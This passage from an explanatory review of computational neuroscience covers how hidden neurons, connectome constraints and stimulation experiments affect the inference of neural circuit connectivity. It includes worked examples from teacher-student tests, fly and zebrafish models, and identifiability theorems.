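Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of each teacher's neurons and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables, a common choice when population activity seems to follow only a few patterns. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well. They then calculated a line attractor score, log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the student's longest and second-longest time constants. Nair and colleagues introduced this score when they proposed a line attractor in the hypothalamus, and they took values above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both students scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. That is roughly right for the line attractor, but the correct score for the feedforward chain is 0 because all its time constants are the same.

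Five variables cannot form a long chain, so the student can produce a long memory only by giving one pattern an eigenvalue close to 1. Researchers often make this problem worse by choosing the smallest number of variables that explains most of the variance, which would be two at most for these teachers.

The error also occurs when the student has one unit per recorded neuron and the only input is random noise. Qian and colleagues proved that if the recording covers a fixed number of neurons at the end of a chain, then as the chain gets longer, the student's weights approach the true links among those neurons plus one false weight. The neuron that receives signals from the hidden part appears to excite itself with a weight of 1, which is enough to turn a chain into a line attractor.

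The results are better for symmetric teachers, in which the weight from neuron i to neuron j equals the weight from j to i. The student's eigenvalues then always lie between the teacher's smallest and largest, so the student cannot have a longer memory than the teacher. If the teacher is a good enough line attractor and its slow pattern is spread over many neurons, the student is also a line attractor, even when only 5% of the neurons are recorded. The student's individual weights still differ from the teacher's because they include feedback that passes through hidden neurons.

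Partial recording therefore preserves real line attractors of this kind and creates false ones. If a student shows a line attractor, the circuit may be either a line attractor or a chain. The absence of a line attractor in the student is evidence against a symmetric line attractor in the circuit.

Other asymmetric teachers produced similar errors. Qian and colleagues built low-rank teacher networks with all eigenvalues equal to zero. Students fitted to 5% of the neurons had a false line attractor when the teacher had rank 2, and a false plane of slowly fading states when it had rank 3. When the units were tanh instead of linear, some students had stable states or endless oscillations that the teacher lacked. Four fitting methods all produced a mismatch, so a single algorithm is unlikely to be the cause. Qian and colleagues recommend stimulating the real circuit to check a proposed attractor.

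### Adding hidden units to the model

If omitted neurons cause the errors, an obvious remedy is to add them to the model. Bellec, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Fitting summary statistics of neural data with a differentiable spiking network simulator*, using teacher networks based on a recording of 69 neurons in the visual cortex of a monkey watching a film. The teachers' units spike at random, with a probability that depends on their input.

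In the easy version, the teacher had only 69 neurons, all recorded, and maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, recovered the connections well. Bellec and colleagues then built a teacher of 500 neurons. They fitted 69 of them to the monkey recording and required only a realistic average firing rate from the other 431. When they fitted 69-unit students to the activity of the 69 visible neurons, the students' weights had little relationship to the teacher's.

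The student fitted by maximum likelihood reproduced the correlations between neurons poorly. When Bellec and colleagues changed the fitting so that it also compared simulated with recorded activity, the student accounted for 95% of the variance in those correlations, but its weights were still largely uninformative about the teacher's connections.

The student's weights were more accurate when it also had 431 hidden units. They then accounted for 56% of the variance in the true weights among the visible neurons, or 63% if the fitting also matched those neurons' average responses and correlations. These scores, averaged over five starting points, were nearly as high as in the easy version. The student did not need the correct number of hidden units. Ten were enough to avoid the most severe failure, although more gave substantially better results.

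Ten units can presumably carry much of the shared input that would otherwise look like connections among the observed neurons, though they cannot reproduce 431 separate neurons. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) also adds units for unobserved neurons to its model, which it applies to simulated ring networks and to recordings of the cells that track a mouse's head direction.

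Qian and colleagues, by contrast, gave some of their students extra hidden units and still found false attractors. The two results are compatible. Bellec and colleagues scored individual weights, and their student used the same equations as its teacher, which was derived from a real recording. Qian and colleagues examined long-lasting activity in teachers designed to produce it without attractors. Hidden units can therefore help recover the weights in one kind of circuit but fail to reveal the mechanism in another, and we can tell which to expect only by testing with a suitable teacher.

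Denser connections also make inference harder, because the recorded neurons share more input from unrecorded ones. *Inferring and validating mechanistic models of neural microcircuits based on spike-train data* simulated recordings of 20 neurons from networks of 1,000. All three inference methods tested performed well when each possible connection existed with probability 0.1, but the task became harder at 0.3.

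### Correct hidden states with the wrong dynamics

Suppose that a student's hidden variables do match the real ones. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, a preprint, investigated whether this shows that the student has found the right mechanism. They used Hodgkin and Huxley's classic equations for a single nerve cell. Three hidden variables called gates, n, m and h, control how easily sodium and potassium cross the cell's membrane. Each gate x moves towards a value x_∞ that depends on the voltage V:

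dx/dt = (x_∞(V) − x) / τ_x(V).

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings and trained models on the current and voltage alone. They chose the models before fitting a formula that converts each model's hidden variables, together with the voltage, into estimates of the gates. With three hidden variables, the estimates had an average R² of 0.995 on new recordings of the same kinds as those used in training. The average fell to 0.38 with new kinds of stimulation, but models with six hidden variables reached 0.84.

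In voltage-clamp experiments, where the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current, the models' estimates of m had an R² above 0.99. But the rates of change the models gave for m agreed poorly with the true equation, even on the same samples.

This is partly because the voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976, so the hidden variables added little to a score of 0.99. The speed of the gate also matters, because an error of e in the estimate of a gate contributes −e/τ_x to the error in its rate of change. A small error therefore becomes a large one for a fast gate. With a time constant τ_x of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in the gate contributes an error of 0.1 per millisecond. The model's own dynamics add another error, which can offset or increase this one. The comparison seems sound, because it gave high agreement for m when Zang and colleagues applied it to the true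 equations written in different coordinates.

The study covers one simulated cell and particular models, but one counterexample is enough to show that recovering hidden states does not guarantee that a model has the right mechanism. In networks, too, a student's hidden units could reproduce the activity of the hidden neurons while its weights are wrong, so a teacher-student test should compare the weights or dynamics directly. It should also report how well the recorded signals alone predict the hidden ones.

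### Rotating the recorded neurons

Soudry and colleagues proposed changing the experiment instead of the model. In their "shotgun" scheme, a microscope records a different random subset of the neurons at each moment, so no neuron goes unrecorded for the whole experiment.

They demonstrated the benefit on a simulated network of 50 neurons, 16 of which had no connections to one another but received many common inputs from the rest. When they recorded only those 16 for 5 million time steps, they inferred many false connections among them. When they instead recorded a random 16 of the 50 at each step, for the same number of steps, they got a good estimate of the whole network, including the absence of connections among the original 16.

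The scheme works because the inference needs only the average activity of each neuron and the covariance of each pair, at the same moment and from one time step to the next. Every pair of neurons is sometimes recorded together, so the researcher can estimate all these covariances and combine them. This supplies all of S in Qian and colleagues' formula and removes the error due to hidden neurons. Scanning the tissue one block at a time does not achieve this, because neurons in different blocks are never recorded together.

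Soudry and colleagues found that the recording time must grow roughly in proportion to N/p², where N is the number of neurons and p is the fraction recorded at each moment. Recording 10% of the neurons at a time therefore takes about 100 times as long as recording all of them. Even so, for a network of about 1,000 neurons and 100,000 connections, about 100,000 time steps were enough with 10% to 20% of the neurons recorded at a time, and the calculation took less than a minute on a laptop. In the network of 50 neurons, recording only two at a time still revealed the signs of the connections quite well.

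The scheme needs imaging, because repeatedly reinserting electrodes would damage the tissue. The microscope must also eventually cover the circuit and all its inputs. However long the experiment lasts, a neuron that never comes into view can still lead the method to infer false connections. Rotating which neurons are recorded also doesn't correct wrong equations in the model. The bias that Das and Fiete describe arises even when every neuron is recorded all the time, although Soudry and colleagues' method did also work on one simpler type of simulated neuron that it was not designed for.

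A wrong model can still work better than a correct one. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, pooled covariances from simulated sessions that each recorded different neurons. A linear approximation recovered the weights better than a method that used the true nonlinear curve, apparently because the simpler method was less sensitive to gaps in the data. Simeon also found that stimulation helps identify the weights but disturbs the activity under study, so the best amount depends on how many neurons each session records.

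Researchers can also pool recordings from different animals, if the animals have the same wiring. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* does this for the worm *C. elegans*, using recordings that together cover 189 of its 302 neurons. The paper argues that this coverage substantially reduces the bias from hidden neurons, and that combining the recordings gives a consistent estimate if all the worms share the same dynamics. That assumption may not hold, since responses varied considerably between worms in Randi and colleagues' atlas.

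## Adding anatomical and biological constraints

Anatomy can rule out wirings that fit the recorded activity well. Researchers who have a connectome, or map of synapses, can require a fitted model to use only the connections on the map. This removes many unknown weights, but they still have to fit everything the map doesn't specify.

### What a connectome fixes and what it leaves free

Modellers can use a connectome to constrain a model's weights in three ways. A mask sets a weight to zero wherever the connectome has no synapse. A sign constraint forces a weight to be excitatory or inhibitory. A strength constraint makes each weight proportional to the number of synapses, or penalises weights that depart from that proportion.

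Suppose a and b are weights onto the same neuron and the recorded activity determines only their sum, which is 5. If the map shows no synapse for b, then a must be 5. If both synapses exist and are excitatory, a lies between 0 and 5. If the map shows 20 synapses for a and 30 for b, and all are equally strong, then a is 2 and b is 3.

A mask also reduces the number of independent activity patterns a recording must contain to determine a neuron's weights. In the earlier example, a neuron with 10 possible inputs and 6 recorded patterns had 4 free directions. If the connectome shows that only 5 of the 10 inputs exist, the same 6 patterns will usually determine all 5 weights. If 8 exist, at least 2 free directions remain.

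The map leaves out much of what a model needs. Modellers usually have to infer the sign of a synapse from the neurotransmitter the neuron is thought to release. *Connectomes*, a review, warns that mistakes in this step carry over into the simulated activity. It also warns that converting synapse count to strength requires an assumption, and that the two are probably not simply proportional. The map also omits each neuron's time constant and threshold, and the neuromodulators that change how neurons respond without changing the wiring. Neurons can differ greatly in such properties and still behave alike in isolation, but *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that they may then respond very differently to the same perturbation. Finally, the map misses signals that travel outside synapses, like those in the *C.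 elegans* atlas.

Anatomy that researchers build into a model is not a finding of that model. If the mask forbids a connection from B to A, the fitted model will have no such connection, even if the brain has one. Evidence has to come from something the researchers left out of the fit, such as the activity of a neuron they did not record, or the sign of a connection when they supplied only the mask.

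### A model of the fly's visual system

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections, and they fitted it without any recordings of neural activity. The voltage V_i of neuron i follows

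τ_i dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j w_ij max(0, V_j) + r_i + e_i,

where τ_i is its time constant, r_i is its resting voltage, and e_i is the light input, which only photoreceptors receive. Each weight is a product of three numbers:

w_ij = α σ N_ij.

N_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, σ is the sign (+1 or −1), and α is the strength of a single synapse. All connections from one cell type to another share the same α and σ. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five between another such pair. Five synapses between other cell types may be stronger or weaker than five from Mi1 to T4.

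Lappalainen and colleagues took N from the connectome and σ mainly from data on gene expression, with guesses for a few cell types, and kept both fixed. That left 734 free parameters: 604 synaptic strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. (One cell type counts twice because its two ends work separately.)

The connectome is only part of the reason this number is so small. A network of this size with arbitrary weights would have about 2.2 billion free parameters. The fly's visual system consists of hundreds of similar columns, and treating them as identical reduces the number to about 3 million. Limiting connections to nearby columns leaves about 385,000. Allowing connections only between pairs of cell types that are connected in the connectome leaves about 55,000, and taking relative connection strengths from the synapse counts leaves 734. Assuming identical columns therefore removes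 more parameters than the wiring data do, although the regular anatomy of the fly's eye makes this assumption reasonable.

The researchers trained the model to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in an image, using clips from an animated film. A separate decoding network produced the estimate from the neurons' activity at a single instant. It could not compare activity over time, so the modelled neurons had to detect the motion. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such models and compared the predictions of the ten best with results from 26 experimental studies.

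Some cells in the fly's visual system respond more strongly when light gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Experiments had established this contrast preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction was correct for all 32, and the best model was correct for 30. However, models with the same connectome and random values for the free parameters also predicted contrast preference accurately, so training contributed little to this result. The preference probably follows mostly from the signs of the connections. Photoreceptors inhibit most of their targets, so those targets respond to darkening, and a further inhibitory connection reverses the preference. No measured preference went into the model, so the match is a real prediction, but it does not show that training found the right synaptic strengths.

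Direction selectivity is a better test of the training. T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark edges, and each type has four subtypes that prefer different directions. The trained models reproduced this, and they also correctly predicted no direction preference in the cells that supply T4 and T5. To find out what these successes depended on, Lappalainen and colleagues withheld different kinds of information:

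| Prediction | Did it need training on the task? | Anatomical information it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cell prefers brightening or darkening | No, given the full connectome | The signs of the connections |
| Whether T4 and T5 are direction-selective | Yes | Which individual neurons connect |
| Which direction each subtype prefers | Yes | Synapse counts as well |

Trained models predicted activity poorly when they were given information only about which cell types connect. The full set of predictions therefore required both the connectome and the task.

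The asymmetric wiring that the researchers built into the models was not enough on its own to make a cell direction-selective. A cell needs inputs from several columns, arranged asymmetrically, to detect direction. The researchers estimated that 19 cell types have such inputs, but the models predicted that only 12 are direction-selective. Eight of the 12 are the known T4 and T5 subtypes, and the other four are new predictions for experimenters to test.

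The connectome and the task did not narrow the models to a single solution. T4c, one of the T4 subtypes, prefers upward motion in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group had the lowest error, but only 0.4% below that of the group with the opposite preference. In the downward group, two cell types that inhibit T4 (Mi4 and Mi9) had swapped their contrast preferences. The models that remained after discarding those with the wrong T4c preference also had the right preferences in Mi4 and Mi9, so measuring one cell type can resolve ambiguity about others. All 50 fits began from the same parameter values, and there may be other solutions that they did not reach.

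Lappalainen and colleagues also used a teacher-student test to study when this approach should work. Their teachers were feedforward networks that recognised handwritten digits. Each student received its teacher's connections and their signs, but not their strengths, and learned the same task. When the teachers had 10% of all possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in teacher and student had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation was only 0.38, because excluding few connections rules out few solutions. When the students also received rough estimates of the strengths, each wrong by up to 50%, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. The fly model lies between these cases, because synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections only within each pair of cell types.

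### How many neurons to record

The case of T4c suggests combining a connectome with a few recordings. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of how many neurons must be recorded. In the paper's teacher-student tests, the student network has exactly the teacher's wiring, but the properties of individual neurons, such as their gains (how strongly they respond to input) and thresholds, are unknown. With two unknown properties per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons has 2,000 unknowns, compared with a million if every weight were unknown.

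Even with so few unknowns, the task may not determine the activity. Suppose two neurons receive the same input u, and the network's output is the sum of their activities. Gains of 1 and 3 give an output of 4u, and so do gains of 3 and 1. The wiring and the output are the same in both cases, but each neuron's activity is different. Recording the first neuron reveals its gain, and the second neuron's gain then follows from the known output. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, an earlier account of the theory, reports more generally that a connectome often does not determine the activity of a network that performs a given task, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

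Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested this on several teachers, including networks built from the connectomes of two fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks head direction in the adult. Students that had the connectome and matched a small number of recorded neurons also predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance, but students without the connectome could not do so.

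The number of neurons needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns it contains, and not on the size of the network. A network of rank 1, in which W_ij = m_i n_j, shows why. The total input to neuron i from the rest of the network is

Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) = m_i s(t), where s(t) = Σ_j n_j x_j(t).

The signal s(t) is the same for every neuron. Suppose m₁ is 1 and m₂ is −2, and an experimenter works out from neuron 1's activity that its input is 0.5. Then s is 0.5, and the input to neuron 2 is −1. The experimenter can work out the input to every other neuron from this one recording, whether the network has 100 neurons or 100,000. If the network has three such signals, the experimenter needs to record at least three neurons. Without the connectome, m₂ is unknown, so the experimenter can't work out neuron 2's input from neuron 1's activity.

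The choice of neurons also matters. If m₁ were close to zero in this example, s would hardly affect neuron 1, and noise would hide the effect. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which neurons an experimenter should record first. In practice, the fit must also estimate gains and thresholds, so the calculation is less direct than in this example.

In these tests, the students were given the wiring and predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons. Success therefore supports claims about what those neurons do, but it is not evidence that the connectome is correct. The students' connectome also had no errors, which anatomists cannot guarantee for a real one.

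### A simulated zebrafish with known wiring

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tests whether a wiring diagram helps a fit recover the signs and strengths of connections. It uses a computer simulation of a larval zebrafish's body, the water around it and its nervous system, in which every connection is known. Like a real larva, the simulated fish turns and swims to follow moving stripes.

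The circuit to be recovered had 36 units in three groups. Eight units in the early pretectum receive motion signals from the eyes and drive 24 units in the late pretectum. Those 24 combine the signals from both eyes and drive four command units that control swimming and turning. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded all 36 units every millisecond, without noise, under four stimulus conditions that differed in how the stripes moved past each eye. They fitted the models to three conditions and held out the fourth. Each model had to predict the next 256 milliseconds of activity, starting each new step from its own earlier predictions.

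Before fitting anything, Lueckmann and colleagues tested the true circuit. When it received the visual input, its error was zero apart from rounding. Without that input, it did worse than a forecast that every unit's activity would stay the same, because the circuit's activity fades when nothing drives it, whereas the moving stripes had kept the recorded activity going. A researcher who compared models without the visual input would have rejected the correct one. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore gave it to all the candidate models. They also included a signal for whether the fish was swimming, because swimming changes how quickly the early pretectum responds.

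An automated search then wrote the models. A large language model repeatedly edited the code of earlier candidates, and the search scored each new version by its prediction error under the three familiar conditions. One search had no information about the wiring and the other did. The best models from the two searches compare as follows, with activity on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Without wiring information | With wiring information |
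|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar conditions | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, held-out condition | 0.14 | 0.00027 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Error in how activity fades at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

To calculate the connectivity error, the researchers measured how much a small change in each unit affects every unit one step later. They took the difference between the model and the true circuit for each of the 36 × 36 pairs, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. Wiring information made this error 32 times smaller.

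The model without wiring information was extremely accurate under familiar conditions, but its connections were wrong. It largely missed the early pretectum's influence on the late pretectum. Instead, units in the late pretectum drove one another, which they do not do in the true circuit. This shortcut failed when the stimulus changed, but it probably worked otherwise because the activity changes slowly. Each millisecond, the early pretectum's activity moves at most 1% of the way towards its new level, so a late unit's activity one millisecond ago closely predicts its activity now.

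The held-out error of 0.14 is unusually high even for that search. Among the 50 best models from each search, the median held-out error was 0.0083 without wiring information and 0.0003 with it. The searches differed more consistently in connectivity error, with medians of 7.58 and 0.34, respectively.

Part of the improvement in connectivity was built into the model rather than learned from the data. The wiring information included a mask for the 192 possible connections from the early to the late pretectum. It also specified the order of the three groups and which visual signal drives each early unit. Late units could depend only on early units, not on their own past activity. This ruled out in advance the false connections that the other model relied on, which lowered the connectivity error. A score restricted to the connections that the mask allowed would show more clearly how much of the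 wiring was learned from the data.

The fit did find the signs and relative strengths of the connections from the early to the late pretectum, which the mask did not specify. The best model matched the true pattern of excitation and inhibition. It also correctly predicted activity under the held-out condition and how activity fades after a disturbance. These results are good evidence that a mask can help recover a mechanism.

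The fly model, however, predicted contrast preferences correctly only when the researchers supplied the signs of the connections. This may be because Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model only on a task, while Lueckmann and colleagues fitted theirs to the activity of every unit. Few experiments can provide such complete data. Lueckmann and colleagues leave noise and unrecorded neurons to future work, and either could make the signs much harder to recover.

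### Testing the constraints themselves

A constraint can change the wiring rules a model learns while barely changing how well it fits the data. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes a model of the mouse visual cortex whose synaptic weights had to follow a distribution measured in experiments. Ten models trained without this constraint matched the recorded activity about as well; for peak firing rates, the median similarity to the recordings was 0.70 without the constraint and 0.73 with it. But with the constraint, excitatory neurons in one layer of the cortex tended to connect more strongly if they preferred the same direction of motion. Without it, neurons that preferred similar orientations tended to connect more weakly.

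The measured distribution does not specify which neurons should have strong connections, so the first rule was not built directly into the constraint. The rule still depends on the constraint, because the activity alone is compatible with either rule. Anyone who reports such a rule should say which constraints it needs and how well other experiments support them.

If adding a constraint improves a model's predictions of new data, that is evidence for the constraint. Such improvements do not always require a full connectome. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* found that constraints on how cell types connect, similar in kind to Dale's law (each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets), improved predictions of perturbed activity.

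A model with a connectome may also do well only because it has few free parameters, and then a false connectome might work equally well. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test of this for the fly model. It compares the real wiring with a random network and with a rewired one that preserves each neuron's number of connections. All three have the same number of neurons, connections and self-connections, and the same 734 trainable parameters. If the real wiring beat the random network but not the rewired one, the advantage would come from how many connections each neuron has rather than which neurons they link.

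Researchers can also test a model by withholding some of the anatomical data when they fit it. For example, they can supply the signs of 80% of the connections, fit the rest, and compare the fitted signs with the measured signs they withheld. If the model gets the withheld signs wrong, there is little reason to trust its predictions for unmeasured connections.

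## What a perturbation can determine about the weights

An experimenter can stimulate neurons to determine weights that can't be determined from recordings of undisturbed activity. If the network is linear and the experimenter can stimulate and record every neuron, the responses determine all the weights exactly. If some neurons are hidden, the same calculation still gives an answer, but that answer combines direct connections with routes through the hidden neurons.

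### Recovering every weight in the ideal case

In the steady-state network described earlier, x = W x + u, so x = (I − W)⁻¹ u. We can read x and u as changes from the unstimulated state. If an experimenter gives neuron j an input of 1 and records all the neurons, their responses form column j of (I − W)⁻¹. Stimulating each neuron in turn fills in the whole table, R:

R = (I − W)⁻¹, and therefore W = I − R⁻¹.

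In the earlier example, an inhibitory synapse from A to C with a weight of −0.25 exactly cancelled the route through B, which has two weights of 0.5. The full set of responses reveals the hidden synapse:

R = [[1, 0, 0], [0.5, 1, 0], [0, 0.5, 1]]

R⁻¹ = [[1, 0, 0], [−0.5, 1, 0], [0.25, −0.5, 1]].

Subtracting R⁻¹ from I gives −0.25 for the weight from A to C. When the experimenter stimulates B, C responds with 0.5 and A does not respond, so the weight from B to C must be 0.5. When the experimenter stimulates A, B responds with 0.5, which should raise C by 0.25. Since C does not change, A must also lower C directly by 0.25.

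Cell biologists use the same calculation, which they call modular response analysis, to map interactions between genes or proteins. *Untangling the wires* (Kholodenko, Kiyatkin and colleagues, 2002) proposed it for signalling and gene networks.

Experimenters rarely know exactly how strongly they have stimulated a neuron. If neuron j receives an input of s_j instead of 1, column j of the measured responses is multiplied by s_j. Inverting the measured table then gives R⁻¹ with each row i divided by s_i. For example, if the laser drives B twice as strongly as intended, the row for B becomes (−0.25, 0.5, 0) instead of (−0.5, 1, 0). An experimenter who ignored this would estimate the weight from A to B at half its true value and find a false self-connection of 0.5 in B.

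If no neuron connects to itself, every diagonal entry of the true R⁻¹ is 1, so the experimenter can correct the error by dividing each row by its diagonal entry. Dividing (−0.25, 0.5, 0) by 0.5 restores the correct row. But if neuron i has a self-connection W_ii, this correction divides all its other incoming weights by 1 − W_ii, which doubles them when W_ii = 0.5.

The correction also assumes that each stimulus reaches only its target. Suppose A and B are unconnected, but light aimed at A also gives B an input of 0.2. The calculation then returns a false weight of 0.2 from A to B, which rescaling the rows cannot remove.

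### Routes through hidden neurons

Now suppose that the experimenter can stimulate and record only some neurons, the observed ones (o), and the rest are hidden (h). W_ho contains the weights from observed to hidden neurons, and the other blocks of W follow the same pattern. The hidden neurons receive no stimulation, so their activity is

x_h = W_ho x_o + W_hh x_h, which gives x_h = (I − W_hh)⁻¹ W_ho x_o.

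Substituting this into the equation for the observed neurons gives

x_o = [W_oo + W_oh (I − W_hh)⁻¹ W_ho] x_o + u_o.

The expression in brackets takes the place of W, so the calculation returns that expression. Its first term contains the true weights among the observed neurons. The second adds up every route that leaves the observed neurons, passes through hidden ones and returns.

For example, suppose A drives a hidden neuron H with a weight of 0.8, and H drives B with a weight of 0.5. Stimulating A with an input of 1 raises H to 0.8 and B to 0.4. Stimulating B does not affect A. A network in which A drives B directly with a weight of 0.4 gives the same responses in A and B, so we could not distinguish the two networks by repeating these experiments, however many times we did so.

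Stimulation removes the error due to common input. If H drives both A and B but neither drives H, then W_ho is zero and so is the second term. H still makes A and B fluctuate together, but these fluctuations average out if the experimenter stimulates at random times. Qian and colleagues' formula shows that the error remains when activity is recorded without stimulation.

Hidden neurons also make the correction for unknown stimulation strengths less accurate. If neuron A drives a hidden neuron H with a weight of 0.8 and H drives A with a weight of 0.5, A appears to excite itself with a weight of 0.4, although no neuron has a synapse onto itself. Dividing by the diagonal entry then makes all the other weights onto A too large by a factor of 1.67.

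Some unmeasured components are harmless. *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* groups molecules into modules, each with one measured output. At steady state, the levels of the unmeasured molecules inside a module depend only on that module's output and parameters. The method requires modules to be insulated from one another. If we treat A and B as separate modules, H violates this requirement because it carries a signal from one to the other.

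### Recording or stimulating the hidden neuron

If the experimenter can also record H but not stimulate it, stimulating A shows that H rises by 0.8. This determines the weight from A to H, but leaves one equation for the two weights onto B:

W_BA + 0.8 W_BH = 0.4.

A may drive B through H (W_BA = 0, W_BH = 0.5), or it may drive H and B separately (W_BA = 0.4, W_BH = 0). H's spontaneous fluctuations could help distinguish these cases, because B should follow them if H drives B. But B would also follow them if an unrecorded neuron drove both H and B.

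Stimulating H as well resolves the question. B responds with 0.5, so W_BH is 0.5 and W_BA is 0. Stimulating H without recording it is not enough, because the experimenter then knows that H affects B but not how much A affects H. However, the experimenter doesn't need to record H if they can hold its activity constant while stimulating A. This blocks the route through H, so any response that remains in B must have come another way.

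Timing can also help, because a signal that passes through H arrives later. Suppose that all the neurons follow τ dx/dt = −x + W x + u, with the same time constant τ, and the experimenter switches on a constant input of 1 to A. B then responds as follows:

| Time since the input began | B's response, direct weight of 0.4 | B's response, route through H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| τ | 0.106 | 0.032 |
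| 2τ | 0.238 | 0.129 |
| 5τ | 0.384 | 0.350 |
| Steady state | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The relative difference between the two cases is largest while the response is still very small, so an experimenter needs fast, precise recordings, which calcium indicators rarely provide.

The comparison also depends on knowing how fast each connection acts, since a slow direct connection may look like a fast indirect one. *Single module identifiability in linear dynamic networks with partial excitation and measurement* (2020) describes each connection by a transfer function, which specifies how the connection changes a signal over time. In one example, node 1 influences node 3 both directly and through node 2. If the connections through node 2 are unknown, even measurements over time at nodes 1 and 3 cannot determine the direct connection.

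Experimenters who use the steady-state formula must wait until the responses have settled. *Network reconstruction based on quasi-steady state data* (Sontag, 2007) discusses a cell-signalling study in which researchers measured responses after five minutes, when one protein's activity peaked. In the network of A, H and B, responses measured at 2τ would give a weight of 0.34 from H to B instead of 0.5, and a false inhibitory weight of −0.04 from A to B.

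### Which experiments determine all the weights

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, worked out exactly which experiments are enough to determine the weights. In each experiment, the researcher only records some of the variables and sets the values of the others at random, which cuts the randomized variables off from their normal inputs. Hyttinen and colleagues call this a surgical intervention.

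Their *pair condition* applies to an ordered pair of variables (i, j). It holds if at least one experiment controls i and records j without controlling it. If the condition holds for every ordered pair, the data determine all the weights. If it fails for even one pair, some other set of weights would produce the same variances and covariances in every experiment.

In the example where the experimenter records H but never stimulates it, the condition fails for the pair (H, B), so the weight from A to B is also undetermined, even though the experimenter stimulated A and recorded B. In general, a missing pair (i, j) can leave all the weights onto j undetermined, but it does not affect the weights onto other neurons. Correlations among neurons that the experimenter only records do not help, because unknown common inputs could explain them.

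Stimulating one neuron at a time satisfies the condition, but controlling several at once can take fewer experiments. For six neurons, four experiments are enough if they control neurons 1, 2 and 3; 3, 4 and 5; 5, 6 and 1; and 2, 4 and 6. Ten well-chosen experiments could suffice for 252 neurons, although each would have to control about half of them independently. Controlling several neurons at once also gives more accurate estimates for the same total amount of data.

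The result depends on these assumptions:

- The variables affect one another linearly.
- The network settles before each measurement, and its background inputs stay constant while it does.
- No feedback loop is balanced so exactly that the equations for the steady state have no unique solution.
- The values that the researcher imposes are independent of the network's other inputs.
- The amount of data is unlimited.

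The theorem allows feedback and hidden common inputs, which many other methods exclude. It also covers cases like the one in which A's two effects on C cancelled, because it doesn't assume that a missing response means a missing connection. *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines, 2010) allows "soft" interventions as well as surgical ones. Soft interventions add an input without cutting off the normal ones, and ordinary stimulation is closer to this than to surgical control. Hyttinen and colleagues note that the strength of the added input must then be known.

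In a second paper, *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012), Hyttinen and colleagues combined experiments that each record different variables. A pair then counts only if the experiment records the target. This approach suits recordings in which different neurons are visible in each session, but Hyttinen and colleagues warn that most realistic collections of experiments do not satisfy the condition and leave most weights undetermined.

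When the condition holds, the theorem identifies direct effects, which do not necessarily correspond to synapses. The direct effect of A on B is the change in B when A changes and the experimenter holds every other studied variable constant. Like effective connectivity, it depends on which neurons the study includes. In the example, it is 0.4 when the study omits H and zero when H is included. Extrasynaptic signals, like those from RID in *C. elegans*, could also produce a direct effect where no synapse exists.

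Leaving a variable out of a model can make a stable circuit look unstable. In one of Hyttinen and colleagues' examples, variable 1 has a direct effect of −0.7 on variable 2 and an indirect effect through variable 3 of −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64. A model without variable 3 combines these into a direct effect of −1.34. Variable 2 also affects variable 1 with a weight of 0.9, so a signal grows by a factor of 1.34 × 0.9 ≈ 1.21 each time it goes round the loop. A simulation of the two-variable model would therefore produce growing oscillations, although the full circuit settles.

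### Interventions on latent variables

If stimulating each neuron separately is impractical, researchers can model the activity with a few latent variables instead. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, studied what stimulation can determine about such a model. Without stimulation, the latent variables x and recordings y follow

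x(t+1) = g(x(t)) + noise

y(t) = f(x(t)) + measurement noise.

The function g describes how the latent variables influence one another, and f converts them into recorded activity.

They first show that recordings without stimulation determine the latent variables up to an affine transformation. Any two models that fit unlimited data perfectly are then related by

x′ = M x + c,

where M is a table with an inverse and c is a list of constants. The proof requires f and g to be smooth, f to give a different output for every latent state, and the noise in x to be Gaussian with constant variance. If g is linear with weight matrix W, the transformation changes W to M W M⁻¹. This is the similarity transformation that earlier turned an unconnected network into an excitatory one. The data therefore do not determine how the latent variables influence one another.

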